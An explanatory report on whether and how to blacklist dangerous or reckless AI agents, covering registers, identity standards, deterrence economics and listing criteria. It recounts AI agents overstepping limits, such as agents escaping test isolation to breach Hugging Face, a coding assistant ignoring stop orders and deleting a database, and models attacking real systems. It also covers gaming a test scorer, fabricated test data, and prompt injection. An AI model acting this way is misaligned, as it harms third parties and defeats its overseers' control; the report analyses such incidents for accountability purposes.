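# Blacklisting dangerous or reckless AI agents: criteria, enforcement and the risk of false listing

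## What is a blacklist of AI agents, and does one exist?

A blacklist of AI agents, sometimes called a "blocklist" or "denylist", is a shared record of agents that others should refuse or restrict. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. A website, a bank or another agent could consult the record before dealing with an unfamiliar agent, as a shop checks a card against a list of stolen ones. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to run a general list, though parts of one exist. Individual companies shut agents out of their own services, network companies keep records of agents they recognise, and several organisations publish registers of agents' failures.

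The subject drew wide attention in the summer of 2026. Brangham and Norris reported for the US broadcaster PBS that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had violated their restrictions and hacked into another company without being told to, and mentioned similar events at Anthropic and Meta. The Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project funded by the UK government, counted more than 300 reports of AI misbehaviour in July, about twice the June figure (PhoneArena, 2026, citing The Guardian). The observatory relies on users' posts on X, so some of the rise may be due to more people looking for misbehaviour.

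### The layers of an agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments. One of its examples is an agent that compares products in a web browser and buys them. Suppose a shopper asks such an agent to find running shoes for under $100 and pay for them. This involves at least five things that people don't distinguish in everyday speech.

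The *model* is the trained AI system that reads the shop's pages and picks the agent's next step. Many agents can run on one model. The *provider* is the company that builds or offers the shopping agent, and it may have rented the model from someone else. The *operator* is whoever starts the agent and can stop it, while the *user* is the person it acts for. A shopper who runs the agent at home is both operator and user. If a retailer runs the agent for its customers, the retailer is the operator and the shopper is only the user. An *instance* is one running copy of the agent. Chan and colleagues tie each instance to a particular user, so a million shoppers would mean a million instances. They give each instance its own history, tools and memory, and compare it to a running program on a computer.

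Now suppose the agent buys forty pairs. The model may have misread the page, or the provider may have released the agent without a spending cap. The operator may have turned off the confirmation step, or the user may have typed the wrong number. This particular instance may also have had something unusual in its memory. Chan and colleagues point out that instances of the same model can behave differently and may therefore deserve different treatment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, observes that each of these parties controls different layers of an agent's security. A claim that an agent is bad is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which layer it refers to.

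### Blacklists, allowlists, revocation and registers

A blacklist is a list of AI agents to block, and any agent not on it is let in. The *list keeper* decides which agents go on the list, and a *relying service* consults the list and acts on it. With an *allowlist*, relying services admit the listed agents and refuse or restrict the rest. A new shopping agent could therefore use a service with a blacklist on its first day, but would have to wait for approval if the service used an allowlist.

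Revocation is narrower than either. If the shopper notices the forty pairs and disconnects the agent from her bank card, the agent loses access to that card and nothing else. The next shop it visits won't know it was disconnected. Certificates are a partial exception. Chan and colleagues propose that certifiers could verify claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, and later withdraw the certificate. Every service that required the certificate would then turn the agent away, which is close to removing it from an allowlist.

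A public register of incidents does not block any agents. The best-known register with a name that sounds like a blacklist is "Agents Gone Rogue", run by the security company Oso. *Introducing Agents Gone Rogue* presents it as a resource for security and engineering teams, with entries that log the issue, the impact and the resolution. Oso sorts them into three groups: uncontrolled agents, which take unsafe actions on their own; tricked agents, which attackers manipulate; and weaponised agents, which somebody built to attack. Most of the tricked agents were manipulated through *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text in what an agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions.

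A list keeper could not make a blacklist just by copying the names from such a register, because an AI agent was not clearly at fault in every incident. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue* includes, under "uncontrolled agents", a bug in a server of the work-management company Asana that let users of one account see another's projects, though no agent misbehaved. It also lists a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service after an engineer let an AI coding tool fix a problem without the required peer approval. Amazon attributed the outage to a failure of access control, not to the AI's autonomy. Engineers can learn from both entries without settling who was to blame, but a list keeper would have to settle it because a listing has consequences for whoever it names.

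### Dangerous, reckless and toxic

A blacklist also needs a description of the conduct that puts an agent on it. "Dangerous", "reckless" and "toxic" cover most of the cases people worry about, but none of these words has an agreed legal definition for AI agents, so the definitions below are working ones.

A *dangerous* agent is one likely to cause serious harm. Oso's register includes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate roughly 80 to 90% of an espionage operation against about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts, notified the victims and tightened its safeguards. Programmers also use Claude Code for ordinary work, and the danger in this case came largely from the people operating it.

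A *reckless* agent acts despite an obvious risk or an order to stop. According to Oso, the coding assistant of the software company Replit was told to leave the code alone and disregarded the order eleven times. It also made up test data and erased a live database. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* pairs this case with that of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose agent kept deleting her email inbox despite repeated attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and shut it down. The AI Incident Database, another public register, has an entry from July 2026 on a security test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose web domain matched that of a fictional target. The model reportedly took credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of production data. This case is more troubling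 than the other two because, across four runs, the model continued the attack after recognising that the target was probably real.

When lawyers call a person reckless, they usually mean that the person knew of a risk and took it anyway. There is no settled way to show that a model did this. It is much easier to establish what instruction an agent received and what it did next, which is a good reason to define recklessness for agents by conduct. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for reporting incidents proposed by industry, already leaves state of mind aside. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes its draft rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Under the draft, an agent's belief that it was in a simulation may explain an incident but does not cancel the duty to report it.

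*Toxic* agents harass people or pollute shared spaces. Oso's register also includes the case of Chris Boyd, an engineer who connected the agent OpenClaw to his messages so that it could send a daily news digest. It bombarded him and his wife with more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. In September 2026 Reuters documented thousands of agents, which investigators believe were OpenAI's, using a German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then searched for the odd names and stock phrases the agents had used, and found likely activity on at least 14 websites.

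An agent can fit more than one category. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* has a September 2026 entry on agents linked to OpenAI that uploaded thousands of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code, and ran code on other people's servers. Those agents were both dangerous and polluting a shared space.

### What exists in late 2026

Individual companies acting on their own do most of the blocking today. US banks are keeping third-party agents out of customer accounts, even when customers have given the agents their login details, while the banks explore controlled forms of access, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026). United Airlines announced in November that it would block agents from managing reservations and buying flights. It cited leaked credentials, unintended purchases, and federal rules that require a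 human to confirm at check-in that bags contain no banned substances, according to *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026). Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), quoting The Verge, describes other websites doing the same.

United and the banks refuse third-party agents as a class, regardless of an individual agent's record, so their rules are not blacklists in the sense used here. From February 2027, Google will instead require agents to reach Gmail and its Workspace office software through a special protocol, which has annoyed some business customers and developers, according to a summary of reporting by The Information in AIAIAI.FYI's *Security & scams*. This requirement controls how agents connect and does not involve judging them individually.

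Network companies, which carry traffic for many websites, run something closer to allowlists. Cloudflare's *Scanning links for malicious intent*, an entry in its bot directory, points to the keys a site can use to verify that a request comes from the assistant named in it.

The nearest thing to a general blacklist is probably a directory called KnowThat.ai. The identity-verification company Vouched describes it as a public place to check the reputations of AI agents, where the servers that agents connect to can report both trustworthy and malicious behaviour. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), businesses can use it to look up each agent that visits their site. Vouched presents it as a reputation directory, but it could become a blacklist if somebody ruled on the reports and services began to refuse agents because of them. Other companies offer similar services. ZARQ, a scoring service, says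 it has indexed 4.9 million agents and labels each one trusted, caution or untrusted. The security firm SecureAuth opened its own Agent Trust Registry to the public in April 2026, according to BriefGlance's *SecureAuth's New Registry Aims to Tame the 'Wild West' of AI Agents* (2026). Private ratings that use different methods can easily disagree about the same agent, and nobody is obliged to act on a low score.

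One working system pools judgements across organisations, but it lists people, not AI agents. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto created Vouch, which is separate from Vouched, in response to the large number of worthless AI-generated contributions to open-source projects. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, explains that contributors need someone to vouch for them and that a project can block very bad users by "denouncing" them. Projects can also combine one another's lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. Each project sets its own standards for vouching and denouncing, so a project that imports another's list also imports those standards.

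Efforts to report incidents involving AI agents have moved faster than efforts to block the agents. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, back the SAFE proposal. Its members would report when an AI system enters a third party's systems without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it should not. They would file a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the programme is modelled on NASA's aviation safety reporting, with the software around the agent serving as the flight recorder. The scheme would produce recommended security controls but would not bar any agent. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We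 Built One* describes a smaller reporting channel, FLARE-AI, which is running as a demonstration.

AI agents can now report suspected misbehaviour by other agents through two hotlines launched in September, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research built one for agents that can only fetch web pages, which file a complaint by writing it into the address they request. The other also accepts reports from people, and whoever files a report may make it public, according to the Ukrainian-language *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026). Such hotlines would give a future list keeper plenty of accusations, but somebody would still have to check them.

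### Why some people want a list and others fear one

Vouched argues in its sales material that merchants today can either block all AI agents, losing the genuine customers who sent some of them, or admit them all, including the rogue ones. In its example, a merchant loses $129 by blocking a real buyer's agent and $9,400 by letting in a rogue one. On those figures, a merchant who cannot tell agents apart loses less by blocking them all once more than about 1.4% of visiting agents are rogue (129 divided by 129 plus 9,400). Vouched invented the figures and sells a product meant to solve the problem, but a large gap between the two losses is plausible and would help explain why banks and airlines have adopted blanket rules. If a blacklist reliably removed the worst agents, the rest might be worth admitting, so people who use well-behaved agents also have a reason to want a blacklist.

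Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that shared records can sustain cooperation among parties who will never meet twice, because future trading partners can see bad behaviour and punish it. They ask whether an agent that has violated a contract, perhaps by accident, should be permanently blacklisted, but they leave the question open. The economic theory they survey gives reasons for and against. Some models show that erasing records can leave short-term participants better off. It can also stop everyone from crowding towards the few agents with long, favourable histories, which would leave newcomers without a chance to build one. In another model, where participants can tamper with their own records, cooperation always collapses if they are long-lived and sometimes survives if they last only a moderate time. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents lack the identity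 and registration systems on which any such record depends.

A service may reasonably want to know about an accidental breach, because the other party has still lost money. Permanent listing is harder to defend, because software changes. In February 2026 researchers told the data company Snowflake that a hidden instruction could make its coding agent run malware, and according to Oso, Snowflake patched the flaw 23 days later. A permanent listing would have kept warning people about the flaw after it was fixed.

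Some of the fear is about *false listings*, which name an agent that did not do what it is listed for, or whose conduct did not meet the criteria. A mistake does more harm when more services rely on the list. That harm can also fall on people. OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Google restricted or suspended paying subscribers who had reached its models through OpenClaw, citing "malicious usage", and that some of them lost access to parts of their wider Google accounts.

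That was one company acting alone. People also worried in 2026 that AI companies might share lists of disfavoured users, so that a ban at one company would become a ban at all of them. Companies already exchange some information about attackers. After the espionage case, Anthropic passed technical traces of the intruders to its partners, which few people would object to. Ordinary account bans are far more numerous and less certain. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, or just over one in ten appeals. If Anthropic had sent those bans to a shared list, the people who won their appeals would have needed every other company to undo the ban as well.

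## What would a listing name: a model, a company, a user or one running copy?

A shared blacklist of AI agents could name the model, the provider, the operator, the user or a single running copy. Each choice would shut out different innocent parties and let different culprits through. An account ban has an obvious target, because the company that issues the ban also issued the account. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best case for comparing the options for a shared list, since OpenAI and outside investigators have both published long accounts of it.

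### The breach of Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but many of them got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

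The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as set. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents had found a way to work out the expected answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. They hoped data at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. Between 10 and 13 July the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and copied some private data.

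It took about a week to establish whose agents they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but Hugging Face could not name the model. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. Until then, a list keeper would not have known whose agents to list for this serious misconduct.

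### Whom each listing would hit

A listing could name the model. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Listing the research model would have been accurate but nearly useless, because outside services would not have known they were dealing with it, and OpenAI stopped running it altogether on 25 July. The model also goes by two names, HPIM (for "highly-persistent internal model") among the investigators and IM1 in OpenAI's summary.

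Listing GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered about one attacker in twenty, along with every legitimate product built on that model. It would also have affected the investigators, who used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to sift through the transcripts. European Commission guidance on the EU's AI Act also treats an agent as more than the model inside it. Listing a model makes most sense when different operators' agents built on it show the same fault.

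Listing the company would have covered more agents than listing either model from the first attack. On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model, also unreleased, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. Listing either of the earlier models would have missed them. There is also a good argument that the company was responsible. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and that on 27 June the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. But listing OpenAI would also have shut out everyone who uses its agents for ordinary work. Listing the provider would be even harder to justify in a case like the espionage operation that used Claude Code, where the culprits were customers of the provider,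 Anthropic.

The operator is often a better target. OpenAI was both provider and operator here, but a list keeper could still have named only the agents that OpenAI ran in its research environment. That would have covered all the attackers and spared OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's later tests give some support for treating the same model differently in the two settings. The tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and its *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls. However, this is the company's own measurement on a single test, so it is weak evidence of how customers' agents behave elsewhere.

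A service using the list could apply such a listing only if it could tell research traffic from customer traffic. Hugging Face's defences rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Agents then looked for other routes, some of which ran through bystanders' systems.

No user had asked for the attack. The agents used 14 login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, took over an application that someone else was running on the cloud service Modal, and stored files in the account of a customer of a third company. A list based on the account names in the logs would therefore have named the victims. Listing a user is fair when that person gave the harmful instruction, and the listing would still apply if they switched to another agent. But a mistaken listing would also follow an innocent person from one agent to the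 next.

The remaining option is to list instances, which would have needed about 700 entries. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The agents that stopped included the eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. By the time Hugging Face announced the breach, most of the entries would have named programs that were no longer running. An instance can also hand its work to another that its listing doesn't cover. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others.

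The argument for listing individual copies is that they did not all behave alike. OpenAI quotes the written reasoning of one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face: "clearly unethical. We won't." Any broader listing would have treated that copy the same as the attackers. But such refusals were uncommon. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack took off, more than 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. When nine in ten copies do the same thing, the cause probably lies in something they share, and listing them individually spares only the few that did not join in.

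A reasonable rule is to name the narrowest thing that the offending copies have in common. In the Hugging Face case, that was OpenAI's research environment. For a shopping agent that keeps ordering forty pairs of shoes for different customers, it would be the product. In the espionage case, it was the account holders.

### Giving an agent a lasting identity

None of these listings works unless a relying service can recognise the listed party when it comes back. Automated visitors to a website usually announce themselves with a line of text, which anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, a standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), adds a signature that is very hard to forge. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the basic design while working at Cloudflare and Google. It works as follows:

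1. Whoever is responsible for the agent creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes a pointer to the directory.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. If they match, the request came from someone who holds the private key.

A website could then look up the key, or the web domain that published it, in a blacklist. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) specifies the pointer and the directory. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card that lists the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys.

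Whom a listing affects depends partly on who holds the signing key. If a provider signs for all its customers with one key, a website that blocks the key blocks all of them, but if each operator has its own key, the website can block just one. In either case, the signature only proves control of a key, and the website may still not know who is legally answerable for the agent. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) makes this point about ERC-8004, a proposed blockchain registry for agents. The registry provides a "protocol identity" (a persistent identifier) but no "economic identity" that ties the agent to someone who can be held to account.

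Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a way to link an agent to whoever is responsible for it, which came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. The agent would register with an independent registry, which would record the legal person responsible for it and issue a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. Like a licence plate, the identifier would not show a shop who was behind the agent, but the shop could ask the registry to trace that person if something went wrong.

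The agent would also have a profile listing its underlying models, its provider, the tests it had undergone and what the person it acts for had authorised it to do. Checks would depend on the stakes. A website might ignore identity for a trivial request, confirm that an identifier exists for a small purchase, and ask for parts of the profile before a large transfer. Hadfield and colleagues think this could begin with existing technical standards and without new legislation.

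The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in the US Congress by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler in September 2026, focuses on how organisations track and control the agents on their own systems. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards within a year of the bill becoming law. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the bill's call for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" on an organisation's systems. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) adds that organisations should verify who built and operates each agent without relying on the vendor's word, and should be able to revoke its access at any time. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal contractors would face more pressure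 to meet them.

Each organisation would keep its own inventory, so the bill would not create a public register. The inventories could still make a blacklist more useful. A bank that heard about a new listing could search its inventory for the agent, which an employee or a software supplier might have brought in without telling anyone. An inventory alone would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and knew they existed, but didn't know in time what they were doing. The bill's provisions on real-time monitoring and tamper-proof logs are more relevant to that failure.

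### Identity reset and what it costs

An *identity reset* means dropping a listed identity and returning under a new one. With Web Bot Auth alone, an operator could do this with a fresh pair of keys and a new web domain. A listing therefore deters misconduct only when

gain from misconduct < (value of the old identity − value of the new one) + cost of the reset.

Gatta and colleagues build an economic model around this comparison. In their model an agent's reputation has a level, *F*, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity, *M*, which measures how much evidence lies behind them. Together these determine *v*, the amount of business that customers entrust to the agent in one period. In each period the agent either works honestly or cheats once and starts again from a worse position. With a simple linear cost for deposits, its earnings for the period are:

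- honest work: *f·v* − *a·κˢ·v* − *c(q)*
- misconduct: (*θ* − *κˢ*)*·v* − *κᴿ*

Here *f* is the agent's fee per dollar of business, *θ* is the share of each dollar it could steal, *κᴿ* is the cost of the reset, and *c(q)* is the cost of providing a good service. The model also allows for a stake, *κˢ*, which is a deposit per dollar of business that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Tying up each dollar of that deposit costs the agent *a*. Leaving out *c(q)*, which only adds to the temptation, cheating brings in more than honest work in the current period whenever

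[*θ* − *f* − *κˢ*(1 − *a*)]*·v* > *κᴿ*.

Suppose a shopping agent handles $10,000 of customers' money a month, charges a 5% fee and could steal 80% of that money. A new identity costs $100 and there is no deposit. The agent would earn $500 this month from honest work or $8,000 from theft. The difference is $7,500 (0.75 × 10,000 in the formula), so theft still earns $7,400 more after the agent pays for the new identity.

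That comparison covers only one month, but a listing is supposed to work by taking away future income. The amount depends on how customers treat the replacement. The table adds the lost fees to the cost of the reset, assuming that a new identity builds up its business at a steady pace and loses an average of $250 a month until it catches up.

| After the listing | What the operator loses | Does the $7,500 theft still pay? |
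|---|---|---|
| The new identity gets full business at once | $100 | Yes |
| The new identity needs 12 months to catch up | $3,100 | Yes |
| The new identity needs 30 months to catch up | $7,600 | No |
| The listing follows the operator to every new identity | $500 a month | No, if it lasts more than 15 months |

The first row shows a problem for blacklists. If services check only the list, a thief with a new name is treated the same as before and has lost only $100. Deterring an operator who values cash today more than later income would take an even longer wait than the table suggests. An operator with many cheap identities could also use them to manipulate ratings and shorten the wait.

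One remedy is to limit how much money newcomers can handle. On the same figures, an agent that handles under about $133 a month gains nothing from stealing a month's business, because a new identity would cost more than the extra money from the theft. The limit would also hold back honest newcomers. It has to be raised at some point, and the temptation to steal grows as it rises. Gatta and colleagues observe that a good reputation is both worth more to keep and more tempting to exploit, since it brings in more money to steal.

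Requiring a deposit is another remedy, but an expensive one. If each dollar of deposit costs the agent two cents a month, then under the formula the agent needs a stake of about 75.5% of the business it handles to make theft unprofitable within the month. It would have to lock up around $7,550, at a cost of $151 out of its $500 monthly fee. A smaller deposit would be enough if the operator also stood to lose future income. The remaining option, shown in the last row of the table, is to list a person or company that cannot easily be replaced. This is the main economic argument for registries that record who is responsible.

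The agents at Hugging Face did not fit the model's assumption that the decision-maker cares about future income. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that knowingly risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the attempt. A threat to their reputation would probably have meant little to them. Any deterrent would have had to work on OpenAI, which had a great deal to lose but didn't know what was happening. The prospect of a listing might have led it to investigate the warning signs in May and June more thoroughly.

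### When does an update make a different agent?

An operator can also change a listed agent without changing its name. Suppose the shopping agent is listed and the operator then rewrites one sentence of its instructions. If the list keeper treats any changed agent as a new one, that edit is enough to escape the listing. But a list keeper who ignores all changes will keep an agent listed after its fault is fixed, as would have happened with Snowflake's coding agent after the patch.

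EU law has a similar problem with systems that change. The AI Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) examines when drift in a running agent's behaviour goes beyond expected adaptation and becomes a substantial modification. It concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A list keeper would also struggle with such an agent, because there would be no fixed version to compare with the one that misbehaved.

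The Hugging Face case shows why identifying a single component is not enough. The hundredfold drop in OpenAI's tests came with a different harness and different instructions, so changes outside the model can have a large effect. Yet the agents of 19 July ran on a different model from those that attacked Hugging Face, and they continued where earlier agents had left off. Changing the model may therefore not change the conduct, especially if the earlier agents' notes and credentials are still available.

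The safer default is to keep a listing on the operator and the named product until the operator shows that a change has removed the cause of the offence. That would normally require testing the agent again, as well as a record of what it consisted of at the time of the offence. The profiles that Hadfield and colleagues propose would contain such a record. They also want identifiers to track an agent's genealogy, since operators can copy agents, split them into separate versions or merge them, and an agent may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. An exact copy of a listed agent should clearly inherit the listing. It is much less clear whether a merged agent with one listed parent should, and the answer probably depends on which parent contributed the faulty part.

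### Traceability and users' privacy

The more reliably a service can trace an agent, the more it can learn about the person the agent works for. Someone might use one agent to book a clinic appointment, compare loans and write to a lawyer. If that agent showed the same identifier everywhere, the clinic, the lender and the law firm could combine their records. Hadfield and colleagues compare the danger to that of a passport linked to a history of where its holder went and what they did. They also point out that identity checks can inconvenience people who don't use agents, if websites start asking them to prove they are human.

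With pairwise identifiers, each service generally sees a different identifier for the same party, so services cannot match their records. This also makes a shared blacklist harder to run. If a shop publishes the identifier of an agent that stole from it, a bank will not recognise that identifier. The registry would have to work out which operator the shop's identifier belongs to, then warn the bank about the identifier that the bank sees. The registry would then hold a record of which agents deal with which services, which is what pairwise identifiers are meant to prevent. Hadfield and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive data with a neutral third party, which would disclose it only through due process of law after an agent has caused harm.

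Most uses of a blacklist don't require a name. A shop only has to know whether the agent it is dealing with is listed, though the list keeper has to know which operator to hold responsible. Publishing a company's name does little harm to privacy, but naming someone who runs an agent at home would amount to publicly accusing a private individual. For home users, the published list should carry only an identifier.

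Gottheimer told Axios that his bill would help companies "know exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks. That is a modest requirement inside a company, because the company already knows its staff and suppliers. If every public website required the same of visiting agents, nobody could send an agent to read about an illness without giving their name. Hadfield and colleagues would vary the requirement with the risk, much as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

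Traceability also works worst against the operators and agents it is most needed for. A malicious operator can cover its tracks, and an AI with no human behind it might run on computers that nobody monitors closely. Under any identity scheme, honest users would therefore give up some privacy while the worst operators stayed out of it. That loss of privacy is easiest to defend at services such as banks and laboratories that synthesise biological material, because an unidentified agent could do serious damage there and the service can turn it away.

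## What conduct and what evidence should put an agent on the list?

Once a list keeper can identify whose agent it is dealing with, it needs rules for what conduct justifies a listing and how strong the evidence must be. No agreed criteria for a general blacklist appear to exist. The nearest models are Cloudflare's rules for removing bots from its allowlist and the draft rules for reporting incidents under SAFE. A list keeper that copied either set would list too many agents and still miss some of the conduct people complain about most.

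### Two sets of rules to borrow from

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for a place on the company's allowlist. A bot has to identify itself reliably, for example with a Web Bot Auth signature or a published list of network addresses. It also has to request pages at a reasonable rate, never attack a site, and obey *robots.txt*, the file in which a website states what automated visitors may do. Cloudflare gives six examples of breaches that cost a bot its place:

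- The bot's traffic does not match its stated purpose.
- An AI crawler, a program that collects web pages, ignores the delay a site has requested between visits.
- The operator adds network addresses that other services also use.
- The operator adds a block of addresses that it did not mention when it applied.
- An attacker breaks into the service's addresses.
- The service has security flaws that nobody has patched.

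Of Cloudflare's grounds for removing a bot from its allowlist, only the mismatched purpose and the ignored delay concern how the bot treats websites. The rules on adding addresses keep Cloudflare's records accurate, and an operator whose addresses have been taken over by an attacker is a victim. These grounds are reasonable for an allowlist, because Cloudflare is vouching for each bot and may stop when it is no longer sure. Blacklisting an agent accuses it of wrongdoing, and under these rules a hacked company would be accused along with its attackers.

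SAFE deals with more serious conduct. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the first draft, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for public comment on 4 August. Members would report unauthorised access, breaches of confidential data and certain near misses. They would also keep the evidence, which according to Axios includes the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Cybersecurity Dive reports that customers would hear of an incident within 72 hours.

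### Why a reportable event may not justify a listing

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A broad definition suits reporting because a confidential report takes some staff time and starts an inquiry, so it does little damage if the event turns out to be trivial. A listing, by contrast, immediately loses the operator business.

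Some rough arithmetic shows how far apart the two thresholds should be. Acting on a suspicion is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*),

where *p* is the probability that the suspicion is right, *B* is the harm that acting prevents if it is right, and *C* is the harm that acting does if it is wrong. Suppose a rogue shopping agent would cost its victims $50,000. If a needless report wastes $500 of staff time, it makes sense to report at a suspicion of just 1%. If a mistaken listing costs an honest operator $200,000 in lost sales, the list keeper should be at least 80% sure.

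If the agent could do $10 million of damage, the formula would justify the same listing at a suspicion of 2%, and about 49 of every 50 agents listed at that level would be innocent. The most serious accusations would then need the least proof, which few people would accept as fair. When the potential damage is that large, a short restriction during an investigation is better, because it does less harm if the suspicion is wrong and doesn't lower the standard of proof for a full listing.

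SAFE's rule that intent does not matter is easier to apply to listing, but the cause of an act still matters because it helps predict whether the agent will repeat it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

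Anthropic then re-ran parts of the incidents with edited evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 became significantly less likely to continue attacking when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour as signs that the target was real became clearer, and it stopped only when they were unambiguous. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented much of what Opus 4.7 did, but probably not what Mythos 5 did. A list keeper can investigate what caused the conduct without assigning blame.

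### What the criteria have to settle

Whoever runs a blacklist has to decide whether an agent must cause harm before it is listed. The OECD's monitor of AI events separates "incidents", where harm has occurred, from "hazards", where it plausibly could. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026) classes the leak as a hazard because there was no sign of actual harm. A blacklist that counted only actual harm would have left out Snowflake's coding agent until an attacker had used its flaw on a customer, while one that counted any plausible harm could include a large share of the agents that read untrusted web pages. A workable middle course is to count dangerous acts whether or not they did damage. For example, an agent that emailed a bank's customer records to a stranger would qualify even if the email bounced.

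Whether one act is enough to list an agent should depend on how serious the act is. In its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic found six runs in which Claude had attacked real systems, or roughly one in 23,500. A rule that required frequent misconduct would miss behaviour this rare, even when it is as serious as the PyPI attack, which was one of the six. In four of the others, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company during the same exercise. It seems better to count these four as one mistake than as four offences, since copies of an agent in the same situation tend to repeat one another's errors.

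For lesser misconduct, such as spam, a pattern is the fairer test, but the list keeper has to account for how much each agent is used. Suppose ten people complain about an agent that has done ten million tasks, and three complain about one that has done a thousand. The second agent's complaint rate is 3,000 times higher, but a simple count would list the first agent before it. Providers usually have the usage figures, so a list keeper would need their cooperation or a good estimate.

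An agent may defraud a shop because of prompt injection, in which a stranger's hidden text changes what the agent does. The shop may not care about the cause, and other shops need a warning because the agent remains dangerous until somebody fixes the weakness. If the list has only one kind of entry, its keeper must either leave the agent off or accuse the operator of fraud it did not commit. The list could instead carry separate grounds, so that an entry for a compromised agent states the weakness and makes no claim of misconduct. A misconduct entry becomes fair if the operator knows about the weakness and keeps the agent running anyway.

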